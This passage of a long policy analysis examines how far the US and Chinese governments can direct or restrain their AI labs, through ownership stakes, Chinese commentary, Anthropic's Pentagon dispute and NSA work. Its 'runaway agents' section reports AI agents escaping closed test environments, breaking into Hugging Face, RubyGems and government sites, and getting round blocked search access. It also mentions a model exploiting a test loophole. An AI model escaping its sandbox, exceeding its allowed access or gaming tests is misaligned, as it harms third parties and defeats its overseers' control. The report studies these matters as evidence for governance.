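Most Chinese AI labs are private, so the rule on governments entrusting or directing private bodies fits them better. In a 2005 case about the rescue of the South Korean chipmaker Hynix, the WTO's Appellate Body held that direction requires more than encouragement and will usually involve some threat or inducement. It also allowed investigators to infer direction from the circumstantial evidence as a whole, since governments rarely publish such instructions.

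This standard comes closer than the other measures to testing whether a government has used its power to direct companies. An American analyst who thinks officials directed DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei's chips would have to show what those officials threatened or offered. The standard is less suited to measuring the power to restrain companies, because it concerns whether a government got a company to provide a subsidy. A company that has never received an order could fall short of the standard and still stop what it was doing at once if officials told it to.

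### DeepSeek's first round as a test case

DeepSeek's first funding round shows how much the choice of measure matters. The figures here come from separate reports. The round raised about $7.4 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang himself contributed 20 billion yuan, or about 40 per cent of the money, and cites a valuation between $52 billion and $59 billion. The other investors therefore put in about $4.4 billion, which at those valuations gives them a combined stake of between 7.5 and 8.5 per cent.

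Two further sources can be used to check this range. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, based on Korrun's stock-exchange filing, which supports the lower valuation and therefore the higher stake. The company register also supports the higher stake. DeepSeek's registered capital was 15 million yuan in April, according to ciw.news, and about 16.45 million just before the second round, according to 刘. If outside investors bought all the new capital, they held 8.8 per cent. This is slightly above the range because the round raised nearer 51 billion yuan than 50 billion. Subtracting Liang's 20 billion from 51 billion leaves 31 billion, which is also 8.8 per cent of the 350.88 billion valuation implied by Korrun's filing.

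The state AI fund invested about 0.98 billion yuan in DeepSeek, according to 郑, which works out to a stake of 0.28 per cent. Even if the state had owned every outside investor, DeepSeek would have fallen below the 10 per cent cut-off used in the equity studies. But the state fund was reportedly the only outside investor with voting rights, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the stakes.

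The second round brought in far more state money but did not change the classification. State investors own only about 4.9 per cent of DeepSeek, including the state fund's original holding, now diluted to about 0.23 per cent.

That total relies on the report that state investors supplied 27 per cent of the second round, a share that depends on which investors count as the state. The partnership stakes of China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, an investor linked to China Life and two linked to the investment bank CICC add up to 24.9 per cent, so treating each of them as wholly state-owned reproduces most of the reported share. But the state-owned CITIC group holds only about a fifth of CITIC Securities, so multiplying the percentage stakes along the ownership chain would give a lower figure.

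Liang's shareholding also understates his power. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) puts his stake at 67.4 per cent, down from 81.65 per cent in June and barely above the two-thirds of votes needed for the most important decisions. But Liang also controls the votes of the partnerships that hold most of the outside money, so he would still have two-thirds of the votes after another funding round on the same terms.

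### The same measures applied to OpenAI

Researchers can apply these measures to an American lab to distinguish those that detect state control from those that detect any close relationship with a government.

| Measure | DeepSeek in late 2026 | OpenAI | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| State stake of at least 10% | No, about 5% at most | No US government stake in the ownership split that OpenAI announced in October 2025 | Possible control, depending on the other shareholders |
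| Special rights for a small state stake | Reportedly votes that other outside investors lack, but no known veto | None known | Influence beyond what the money would buy |
| Party organization | Expected once three full party members work there | No equivalent | Party presence |
| State-linked investors | Yes, including China Mobile | Yes, but foreign: MGX of Abu Dhabi | A financial tie |
| Government contracts | Alleged work for military research institutions | A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 | A commercial tie |
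| Leaders' official connections | Liang met Xi Jinping and the premier in 2025 | A former head of the National Security Agency joined the board in 2024 | A personal tie |

The last three measures give a positive result for both labs. An analyst who calls DeepSeek a state agent because of its investors, alleged military work and meetings with leaders would have to say something similar about OpenAI, whose military contract is better documented. The MGX investment shows particularly clearly that counting state-linked deals can mislead, since the government behind it has no legal authority over an American lab.

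The presence of party organizations distinguishes the two labs, but only because American companies don't have them. It would equally distinguish a Chinese company in any other industry from OpenAI. Both labs fall on the same side of the 10 per cent cut-off, so that measure would miss any difference that does exist between them.

Special rights are the best of these measures, because a government's money alone would not buy them. This measure also works outside China. In 2025 the US government took a golden share in U.S. Steel, with a veto over decisions such as moving its headquarters, as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Two months later it agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, just under the researchers' cut-off, and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its single share in U.S. Steel gave it far more influence than its Intel stock,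 which was worth billions of dollars.

None of these measures would have detected one of the clearest recent uses of state power over Chinese labs. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its approval. The agency needed no shares, board seat or contract to give this order. If the companies complied and went without investment they wanted, the case is better evidence than any shareholding that the state can restrain firms. Washington's pressure on Anthropic in 2026 is the same kind of evidence for the United States.

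Researchers could collect such cases systematically, recording what officials demanded, what the company wanted, whether it complied and what it lost by complying. They would have to allow for cases they cannot see. If a Chinese company complies with a demand made in a private phone call, researchers have no record to count, whereas an American company that refuses a demand may say so publicly and go to court. A simple count would therefore probably understate how much Chinese officials demand and overstate how defiant American companies are.

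## The Chinese view that American AI is driven by capital and beyond state control

Chinese commentators on American AI often describe companies as having influence over the government, the reverse of what researchers look for when they measure state influence. They say that investors' demands and rivalry between labs determine how fast AI develops, and that Washington depends too heavily on a few companies to restrain them.

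Li Yang's column *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026) gives one of the fullest versions of this view. It appeared on September 28 in China Daily, an English-language newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's propaganda department. Li argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised extraordinary sums on the promise of more powerful models, and that their valuations reward "scale, speed and market share". Safety work costs money, delays releases and may expose weaknesses. Capital and computing power therefore grow much faster than oversight, which Li calls "fragmented and largely voluntary".

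Li argues that spending on AI has become a major source of American growth, tying financial markets, chipmakers and government procurement to the fortunes of a few companies. Officials who fear slower growth or losing the lead are under pressure not to regulate those companies. The labs also lobby over the rules. They can afford expensive audits that smaller rivals cannot, so rules they help write may protect them from competition.

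Li complains that nobody is in control and that the people who could take control have reasons not to. Despite the headline, Li never claims that Washington lacks the power to act. The column ends by calling for independent evaluations, prompt disclosure of incidents, legal liability and emergency shutdown mechanisms, which would be pointless if no government could impose them.

Other Chinese writers put more weight on competition. *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？*, an article from the Hong Kong news site 香港01, says a company that slows down alone may lose users and capital to a competitor whose model is one version ahead. In the same article, Zhu Youping, a researcher at the State Information Center, a body under China's planning agency, says the labs' warnings mix real anxiety with commercial motives. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, says in Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'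 is not real conflict* that "no company will actually slow down."

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University instead argued in China-US Focus in September 2025 that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan revealed the administration's closeness to the "tech right", including a "pro-capital innovation culture". On this account, the government agrees with the companies rather than being controlled by them. Such a government could change its mind, or voters could replace it, whereas a government that depended on the industry for growth would hurt the economy by restraining it, whatever the government believed.

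### Capital in the party's vocabulary

Chinese readers know this kind of argument from domestic politics. In December 2020, a month after regulators stopped Ant's share sale, the party's Politburo called for preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital", and the phrase became the slogan of the crackdown on technology companies. The party still accepts a role for capital. In a speech that the party journal *Qiushi* published in 2022, Xi Jinping said that a socialist market economy would have many kinds of capital, and that the state should use its benefits, control its harms and set "traffic lights" for it. That April, Xi told the Politburo that capital by nature seeks profit and does immeasurable damage if the state fails to regulate it.

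In this view, the United States has capital without traffic lights. Li's column does not use the official phrase, so the phrase's influence on it is only a reasonable guess. The reasoning also extends beyond officials and scholars. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, a pharmaceutical worker in Shanghai says that no business would ever impose restrictions on itself, just as drivers would never ask for "all red lights".

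An essay in the journal *Beijing Cultural Review* borrows more directly from Marxism. Lu summarizes it in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* for ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. According to the essay, American "monopolistic tech capital" has long dominated the global AI industry. The essay argues that American developers and their backers played up the rivalry with China and pushed for export controls to gain profit and technological advantage.

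In Marxist theory, monopoly capital means the few giant firms that remain once competition has eliminated the rest, and Lenin argued that such firms and the state grow together. On this view, a state that serves the largest companies has no separate interest to set against theirs, which is a deeper reason to doubt that Washington would restrain its labs. But a Marxist could equally conclude that the state uses the companies. The essay, in Lu's summary, describes the companies as pushing the state.

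Export controls are an awkward example for this view. Nvidia lost sales because of the controls and called them misguided, while Anthropic lobbied for stricter ones, so any decision in Washington would have disappointed some large American company. Jeffrey Ding, who edits ChinAI, considers *Beijing Cultural Review* an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals, but he also notes that Chinese thinkers have misperceived American technology strategy before. Chinese analysts may be treating quarrelling organizations as a single actor called "capital", much as some American writing does with "the party-state".

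### Industry money in Washington

American critics of the industry have collected much of the evidence about lobbying. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Several of Trump's AI officials came from the industry, including Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at the data company Scale AI.

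The companies have also used China as an argument. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. Transformer is funded mainly by a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so its journalists are not neutral about safety rules, but the donations and appointments are public facts.

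These facts are better evidence that AI companies have access to Washington than that they control it. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The industry has also lost public fights. Many technology companies wanted a budget bill to ban AI regulation by the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

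### Trump's refusal to apply the brakes

Trump's own statements support the Chinese view better than the lobbyists' do. In late July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers, Trump said that his administration was considering controls but did not want restrictions, according to 世界新聞網's *因應AI風險 專家：關鍵在建構防禦又不拖慢創新*. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *AI发展须降速？*, a Xinhua report on those posts by Tan Jingjing (谭, 2026), adds that he dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax and told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that data centres were the oil of the next 20 to 25 years.

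On September 26, at the end of a summit with Xi, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that his reason was the American lead in AI, which he put at a year or more. The two governments had just agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

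These statements are strong evidence that Trump did not want to restrain the labs, but they tell us little about whether he could. Tan reports that in the same September 14 posts, Trump claimed the government had powerful criminal and regulatory tools to use against AI companies. That boast is also poor evidence of the government's power, but a Chinese analyst who cites Trump's refusal as proof of weakness has to account for it.

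Another problem for the capital-driven account is that the heads of three leading labs publicly supported a slowdown and the president refused it. Two days before Trump's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress at the frontier, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Ma and others answer that the executives didn't mean it. They may be right, but if calls for speed and calls for caution both count as capital serving itself, no company statement can count against the theory, and only companies' conduct can test it.

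Zheng Youde (郑, 2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, handles this more carefully. Zheng finds it very odd that the labs kept improving their models while warning about them, but accepts that this does not directly prove they were spreading panic on purpose. He concludes that their warnings could be based on real risks and still serve their commercial interests.

Rivalry with China, rather than the influence of capital, could also explain Trump's refusal. In another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese specialists say anxiety about China is distorting Washington's priorities. If they are right, Beijing could remove much of the obstacle by accepting the same limits, but doing so would change little if the obstacle is investors.

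### The White House accord

Three days after the remark about brakes, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to 聯合新聞網's *美專家：AI產業成功仰賴人們信任 建立信任需監管介入*, the companies promised "robust internal controls" against cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and promised to keep their systems from breaking into other systems in unintended ways. They also agreed to use an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding.

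The accord looks like confirmation to anyone who thinks Washington cannot restrain its labs. After a summer of break-ins, the president got the companies to promise to police themselves. Aalok Mehta, who runs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discussed the policy with Taiwan's Central News Agency in an interview carried by 聯合新聞網. He said that competition with China limits how far the administration will go and that the president had clearly chosen self-regulation. He also cited polls in which 70 to 80 per cent of Americans wanted some regulation. The administration must have a strong reason to pass over such a popular measure, but that reason could be Trump's convictions as easily as the companies' money.

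The signatures are poor evidence of whether AI companies obey the government. Amodei had asked for independent evaluators more than two weeks earlier, so Anthropic was agreeing to something close to its own proposal. If a company broke the accord, the officials' response would be better evidence.

### The runaway agents

Chinese writers call the events of summer 2026 *shikong*, or loss of control. The word refers here to AI systems escaping their developers' control. The incidents are direct evidence of that problem, but not of companies escaping their government's control.

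In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment found a flaw in a supplier's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for secret information to use in the test. *三巨头罕见停战，人类距离AI失控还有多远* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), says about 700 agents took part in the attack and 41 servers were compromised. It also says that in May OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, by uploading more than 2,000 malicious packages, which forced it to suspend new registrations for four days.

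In *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun (胡, 2026) describes a smaller incident on September 20 that began with an ordinary task. OpenAI had asked an agent to find the author of a blog post. The agent's search tool returned nothing, and the system blocked its attempts to reach Google and Bing. The agent then found a hole in its closed environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest alarm within 12 minutes and staff stepped in three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the training run.

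OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had interfered during the summer with websites of the US government, which is supposed to be able to restrain the company. Hu reports findings by the research company Transluce that agents tried and failed to break into the Education Department's site, and used login details they had found online to take data from a site linked to the Commerce Department.

Huxiu's article best connects these incidents to the question of state control. OpenAI did not tell the affected parties about the RubyGems attack, which independent researchers exposed only four months later. The United States has no independent body to investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed would have no power to halt training or deployment. A government that learns of an incident from outsiders,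 four months late, is poorly placed to vouch for its companies' conduct. Li adds that the labs deserve scrutiny for calling an intrusion "misalignment" or announcing a pause only after others have exposed the problem.

Chinese commentary is more varied than this suggests. Hu quotes Americans on both sides, does not blame capital, and concludes that it is a mistake either to neglect safety or to worry about it too much. Zheng warns that misbehaviour in tests does not prove that AI in general is out of control.

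The labs' response also counts against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. OpenAI paused training of its newest models in September, its second pause in three months by Hu's count, and Anthropic suspended some training for several weeks. The pauses were temporary and partial, but the companies lost time in a close race. Both companies announced the pauses as their own decisions, so the pauses don't show that Washington could force a lab to stop training.

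The incidents point to a problem that neither the capital-driven account nor Putnam's theory covers. Suppose Washington promised that American labs would keep their agents out of Chinese networks, and every lab meant to comply. An agent could still break that promise by entering a Chinese network while trying to find out who wrote a blog post. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe that neither Washington nor the lab had intended it.

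### What courts and officials can make labs do

American authorities do restrain AI companies, but mostly in narrow matters. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI appealed, objecting that the order violated users' privacy, but it kept the records until the obligation ended that September. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Both cases concerned information the companies held or had used, and neither court limited how powerful a model could be.

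The states are a second source of pressure, and some have passed laws on safety reports and audits. 中評社's *安全與競爭博弈之下 美國AI監管爭議四起* relays a China Youth Daily report that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on September 18 to bring in experts and prepare a framework for AI regulation. Many of the leading companies are in California, so the state could impose binding rules on them even while Washington declined to.

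Federal officials have also left open the possibility of intervening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early October that the government lets companies review their own systems but has the right to intervene if they press ahead regardless of danger, according to 世界新聞網's *中驚洩敏感資料憂削弱資訊控制 美提建AI緊急通報機制*. Mehta says the Federal Trade Commission has a representative on the White House's AI group, which is considering what enforcement tools it could use. In July, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to 惊蛰研究所 (2026) in *AI越狱、硅谷慌了，人类到底在害怕什么？*, the act would require an emergency shutdown capability for systems that cost over $100 million to train and let officials order its use. Chinese critics say the US government lacks this power to restrain companies, and the bill would grant it only if passed.

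Some Chinese commentators doubt that American AI companies are beyond state control. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* collects reactions to the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, including a prediction on the business site TMTPost that idealistic companies would end up under "the wheels of power". That prediction is hard to reconcile with the view that Washington cannot control its labs, unless the government can direct them but not restrain them.

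### Commercial pressure on Chinese labs

Chinese AI developers face commercial pressure too. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and Thorbecke thinks this competition makes even Silicon Valley's pace look slow. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worry American labs. Thorbecke also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to the American company Frontier Security.

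In September, Anthropic disclosed that Moonshot had forwarded customers' requests to Claude. Some of those requests reportedly contained sensitive Chinese data, and the discovery caused alarm in China about national security. If the reports are right, a Chinese company took a commercial shortcut that damaged one of the party-state's most basic interests, and officials did not prevent it.

Defenders of the Chinese view can reply that control depends on whether the government can overrule the market when it chooses to. Zhu argues that China's small, fast and flexible rules let officials respond to a new danger without waiting for a comprehensive law. The treatment of Ant and the limits on Nvidia chips support his argument. But Beijing also relies on AI for growth, and it softened its 2023 rules partly for that reason. The dependence Li sees in Washington differs from Beijing's in degree, and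 perhaps also in that American companies can resist the government through courts and elections.

### What a promise from Washington would be worth

Anyone who accepts the capital-driven account should expect involuntary defection. An American president might sincerely promise that no lab would train a model above a certain level, and the labs would do it anyway because no law stopped them or because they had persuaded Congress not to pass one, so Washington could offer Beijing only good intentions. A promise that rested on something like the White House accord would clearly have this weakness, since any of the six signatories could abandon the accord without breaking the law.

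Even a binding order might not last. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. That was a new president's choice rather than a failure of control, but Chinese negotiators would still have lost the benefit of any promise based on the order.

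Up to autumn 2026, Washington had not ordered a lab to stop a profitable training run that the lab wanted to finish, so the evidence cannot show whether such an order would fail. That would be the decisive test. If the lab stopped, the claim that American AI is beyond state control would be wrong in its strong form. The weaker claim, that the government has the power to restrain labs but loses the will as restraint becomes expensive, would still stand. A president who thinks of data centres as the next quarter-century's oil might promise restraint in good faith and drop the promise when share prices fell.

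## The Chinese view that American labs serve Washington

Other Chinese commentators describe American technology companies as instruments of the US government. They worry more about what Washington can make its labs hand over or build than about whether it can slow them down. This suspicion is older than OpenAI or Anthropic, and much of the evidence for it came from leaked American documents.

### The Snowden disclosures and the eight suppliers

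In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' messages and files from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers and said they handed over data only when legally ordered to. Such orders could cover Chinese users, because Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Americans make a similar complaint about Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, although Section 702 is more precise about what the government may demand, and a court reviews the programme's rules.

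Chinese state media then attacked eight American suppliers: Cisco, IBM, Google, Qualcomm, Intel, Apple, Oracle and Microsoft. They called them the "eight guardian warriors" and portrayed them as a way for American intelligence to get inside China's networks. Only Google, Apple and Microsoft were among the nine PRISM companies. The main argument against the other five was that Washington could compel them to exploit their position in Chinese networks. American officials were already making the same argument about Huawei.

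The campaign probably cost the suppliers business. Cisco's orders in China fell 18 per cent in the quarter ending in October 2013, though they also fell sharply in Brazil and Russia. Reuters reported in 2015 that the central government's approved purchasing list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Beijing also wanted to build up Chinese suppliers, so it's hard to tell how much of this came from fear of spying.

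Some of the leaked documents weaken the claim that the companies were working for the NSA. They described NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and fitting it with surveillance tools, and a photograph showed them opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. The NSA had also secretly tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, which required no control over either company. Yahoo had challenged the government's surveillance demands in a secret court in 2007 and 2008, and gave way when it faced fines of $250,000 a day. The details became public only in 2014, so until then outsiders would have seen only that Yahoo complied.

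The disclosures are therefore strong evidence that Washington can obtain data from American companies, with or without their agreement, but weaker evidence that it can make a company build something. The Pentagon and Anthropic later argued about the second power.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* recounts what followed, as Anthropic described it in a court petition. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

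On February 23, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon and demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, according to ChinaTalk. The Pentagon gave the company until that Friday to accept. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that the two sides had been negotiating a $200 million contract and that officials threatened to cut the company off. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritize government orders. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that they could not do without it.

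Anthropic refused. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and barred it from federal contracts. On March 4 Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label Washington had previously used only for companies, such as Huawei, with links to foreign adversaries. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to supply anything. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

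### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had issued two designations under separate procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. In August she ruled that it violated the company's right to free speech and found that the Pentagon had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

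Anthropic lost the other case. The federal appeals court in Washington left the second designation in place in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter the model to block work the department considered necessary and covered by its contract. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does and not why. On this reading, they could accept Lin's finding about the Pentagon's motives and still rule against Anthropic.

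The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that military officials had already planned to move all their classified AI work to other models by October. They had found Claude hard to give up. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

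On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

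The Pentagon has not softened its position either. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two prohibitions Anthropic says it kept. But the blacklisting had plainly not ruined the company. It had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in its last private funding round, though its shares then fell back towards their offer price.

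### How Chinese commentators read the dispute

Two English-language surveys describe the Chinese reaction. ChinaTalk's appeared soon after the February ultimatum, and the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) followed a few weeks later. Both draw on a selection of published comment, some of it official or semi-official, and neither measures how common each opinion is. The Atlantic Council also thinks the party-state wanted Chinese readers to see American AI governance as chaotic. The surveys therefore show which arguments circulated in public, but not what Chinese officials concluded.

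Many commentators enjoyed the irony that Anthropic's own government was now treating it like Huawei. Anthropic had warned Washington about China more loudly than its competitors, had stopped serving Chinese-owned businesses, and had accused three Chinese labs of distillation on the day Hegseth summoned it. The business site 36Kr suggested that Anthropic had timed the accusation to help itself in the contract dispute.

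Gao Lingyun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expressed most clearly the view that labs serve the state. He said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests, and that the term loses its moral authority if officials can define it as they please. Other commentators thought that American labs had brought this on themselves by telling Washington that their technology was vital to national security in order to win contracts and favourable rules. They said this gave the government a reason to claim control of the technology. These writers argued that a company could decide whether to work for the military but not how the military would use its product.

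TMTPost said that a hidden struggle between Washington and Silicon Valley had come into the open. It saw no "neutral zone" for companies building the most powerful AI, so it expected idealists like Anthropic to lose. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers believed that China had settled the matter long ago, because Chinese AI companies had never claimed a right to limit what the military did with their models.

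A column by 心智观察所 (Xinzhi Observatory) on the news site Guancha disagreed with the charge of hypocrisy. It argued that Anthropic could consistently oppose both Chinese distillation and unlimited use by the American military, because Amodei considers very capable AI dangerous in anyone's hands. The column accepted that Anthropic had contributed to Washington's rivalry with China by using the language of national security, but attributed this to fear of the technology spreading. If that is right, Anthropic has its own policy, which agrees with Washington's on only some questions.

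Some commentators cited a change in Anthropic's safety policy as proof that the state always overrides a company's ethics. In February the company had dropped its promise to pause training whenever a model reached certain danger thresholds. This is poor evidence, because the Pentagon's demands were about how it could use Claude, and competition with other labs explains the change at least as well.

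American officials say that nobody should trust a Chinese model because Beijing can compel its developer to cooperate. The most serious Chinese argument is that if Washington can punish a lab for refusing military uses, foreign customers have reason to ask whether they can trust American models either. Both arguments make a fair point about future risk, but neither shows that any lab has given in.

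### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

Chinese analysts who distrust Anthropic gained a stronger argument in June, when the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen of the company's engineers were working inside the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign networks. The engineers were adapting Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, for the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the newspaper reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations and that it could help penetrate networks in China or Iran. TechSpot's account of the same report, however, says it was unclear whether the NSA was using Mythos in active campaigns. Neither account establishes whether the engineers took part in any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

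The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk. According to The Decoder, the NSA's use of Mythos was exempt from the ban, and Anthropic probably saw no conflict with its values because its demands to the Pentagon had concerned protecting US citizens. This matters to a Chinese reader because a prohibition on the mass surveillance of Americans does not protect a Chinese company or ministry, so even the lab that resisted the Pentagon most stubbornly may be helping American intelligence against China.

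According to *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit, officials in Beijing feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. They were also drafting possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, said American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military.

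In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, as *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes. His ministry had, however, accused the NSA in October 2025 of infiltrating the centre that keeps China's official time, an accusation repeated in Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*. An official who believes that accusation has good reason to fear what the NSA could do with a more capable AI model.

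The reported arrangement does not show that Anthropic was following orders. The company had just refused the Pentagon in public and could presumably have refused the NSA too, and Amodei has long wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic was most likely a willing contractor that agreed with the work, but that gives the people whose networks the NSA wants to enter little reason to feel safer.

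### Early access for the government

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a system for the government to examine powerful models before release. Officials were to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide when a model was strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

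The system is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final figure is closer to 14, so companies apparently had some influence over even a voluntary arrangement.

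A Chinese analyst could still object to who does the testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the tests as run by the NSA. The agency that breaks into foreign networks would be among the first to learn what a new American model can do to them. The government needs experts in cyberattacks to judge whether a model is dangerous, and it has few of them outside its intelligence agencies. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the NSA was using its 30 days to make the model safer or to find its own uses for it.

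### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully. In a letter to Anthropic on June 12, it barred any foreign national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without US permission. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse in hacking. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company would have to switch both models off for all customers.

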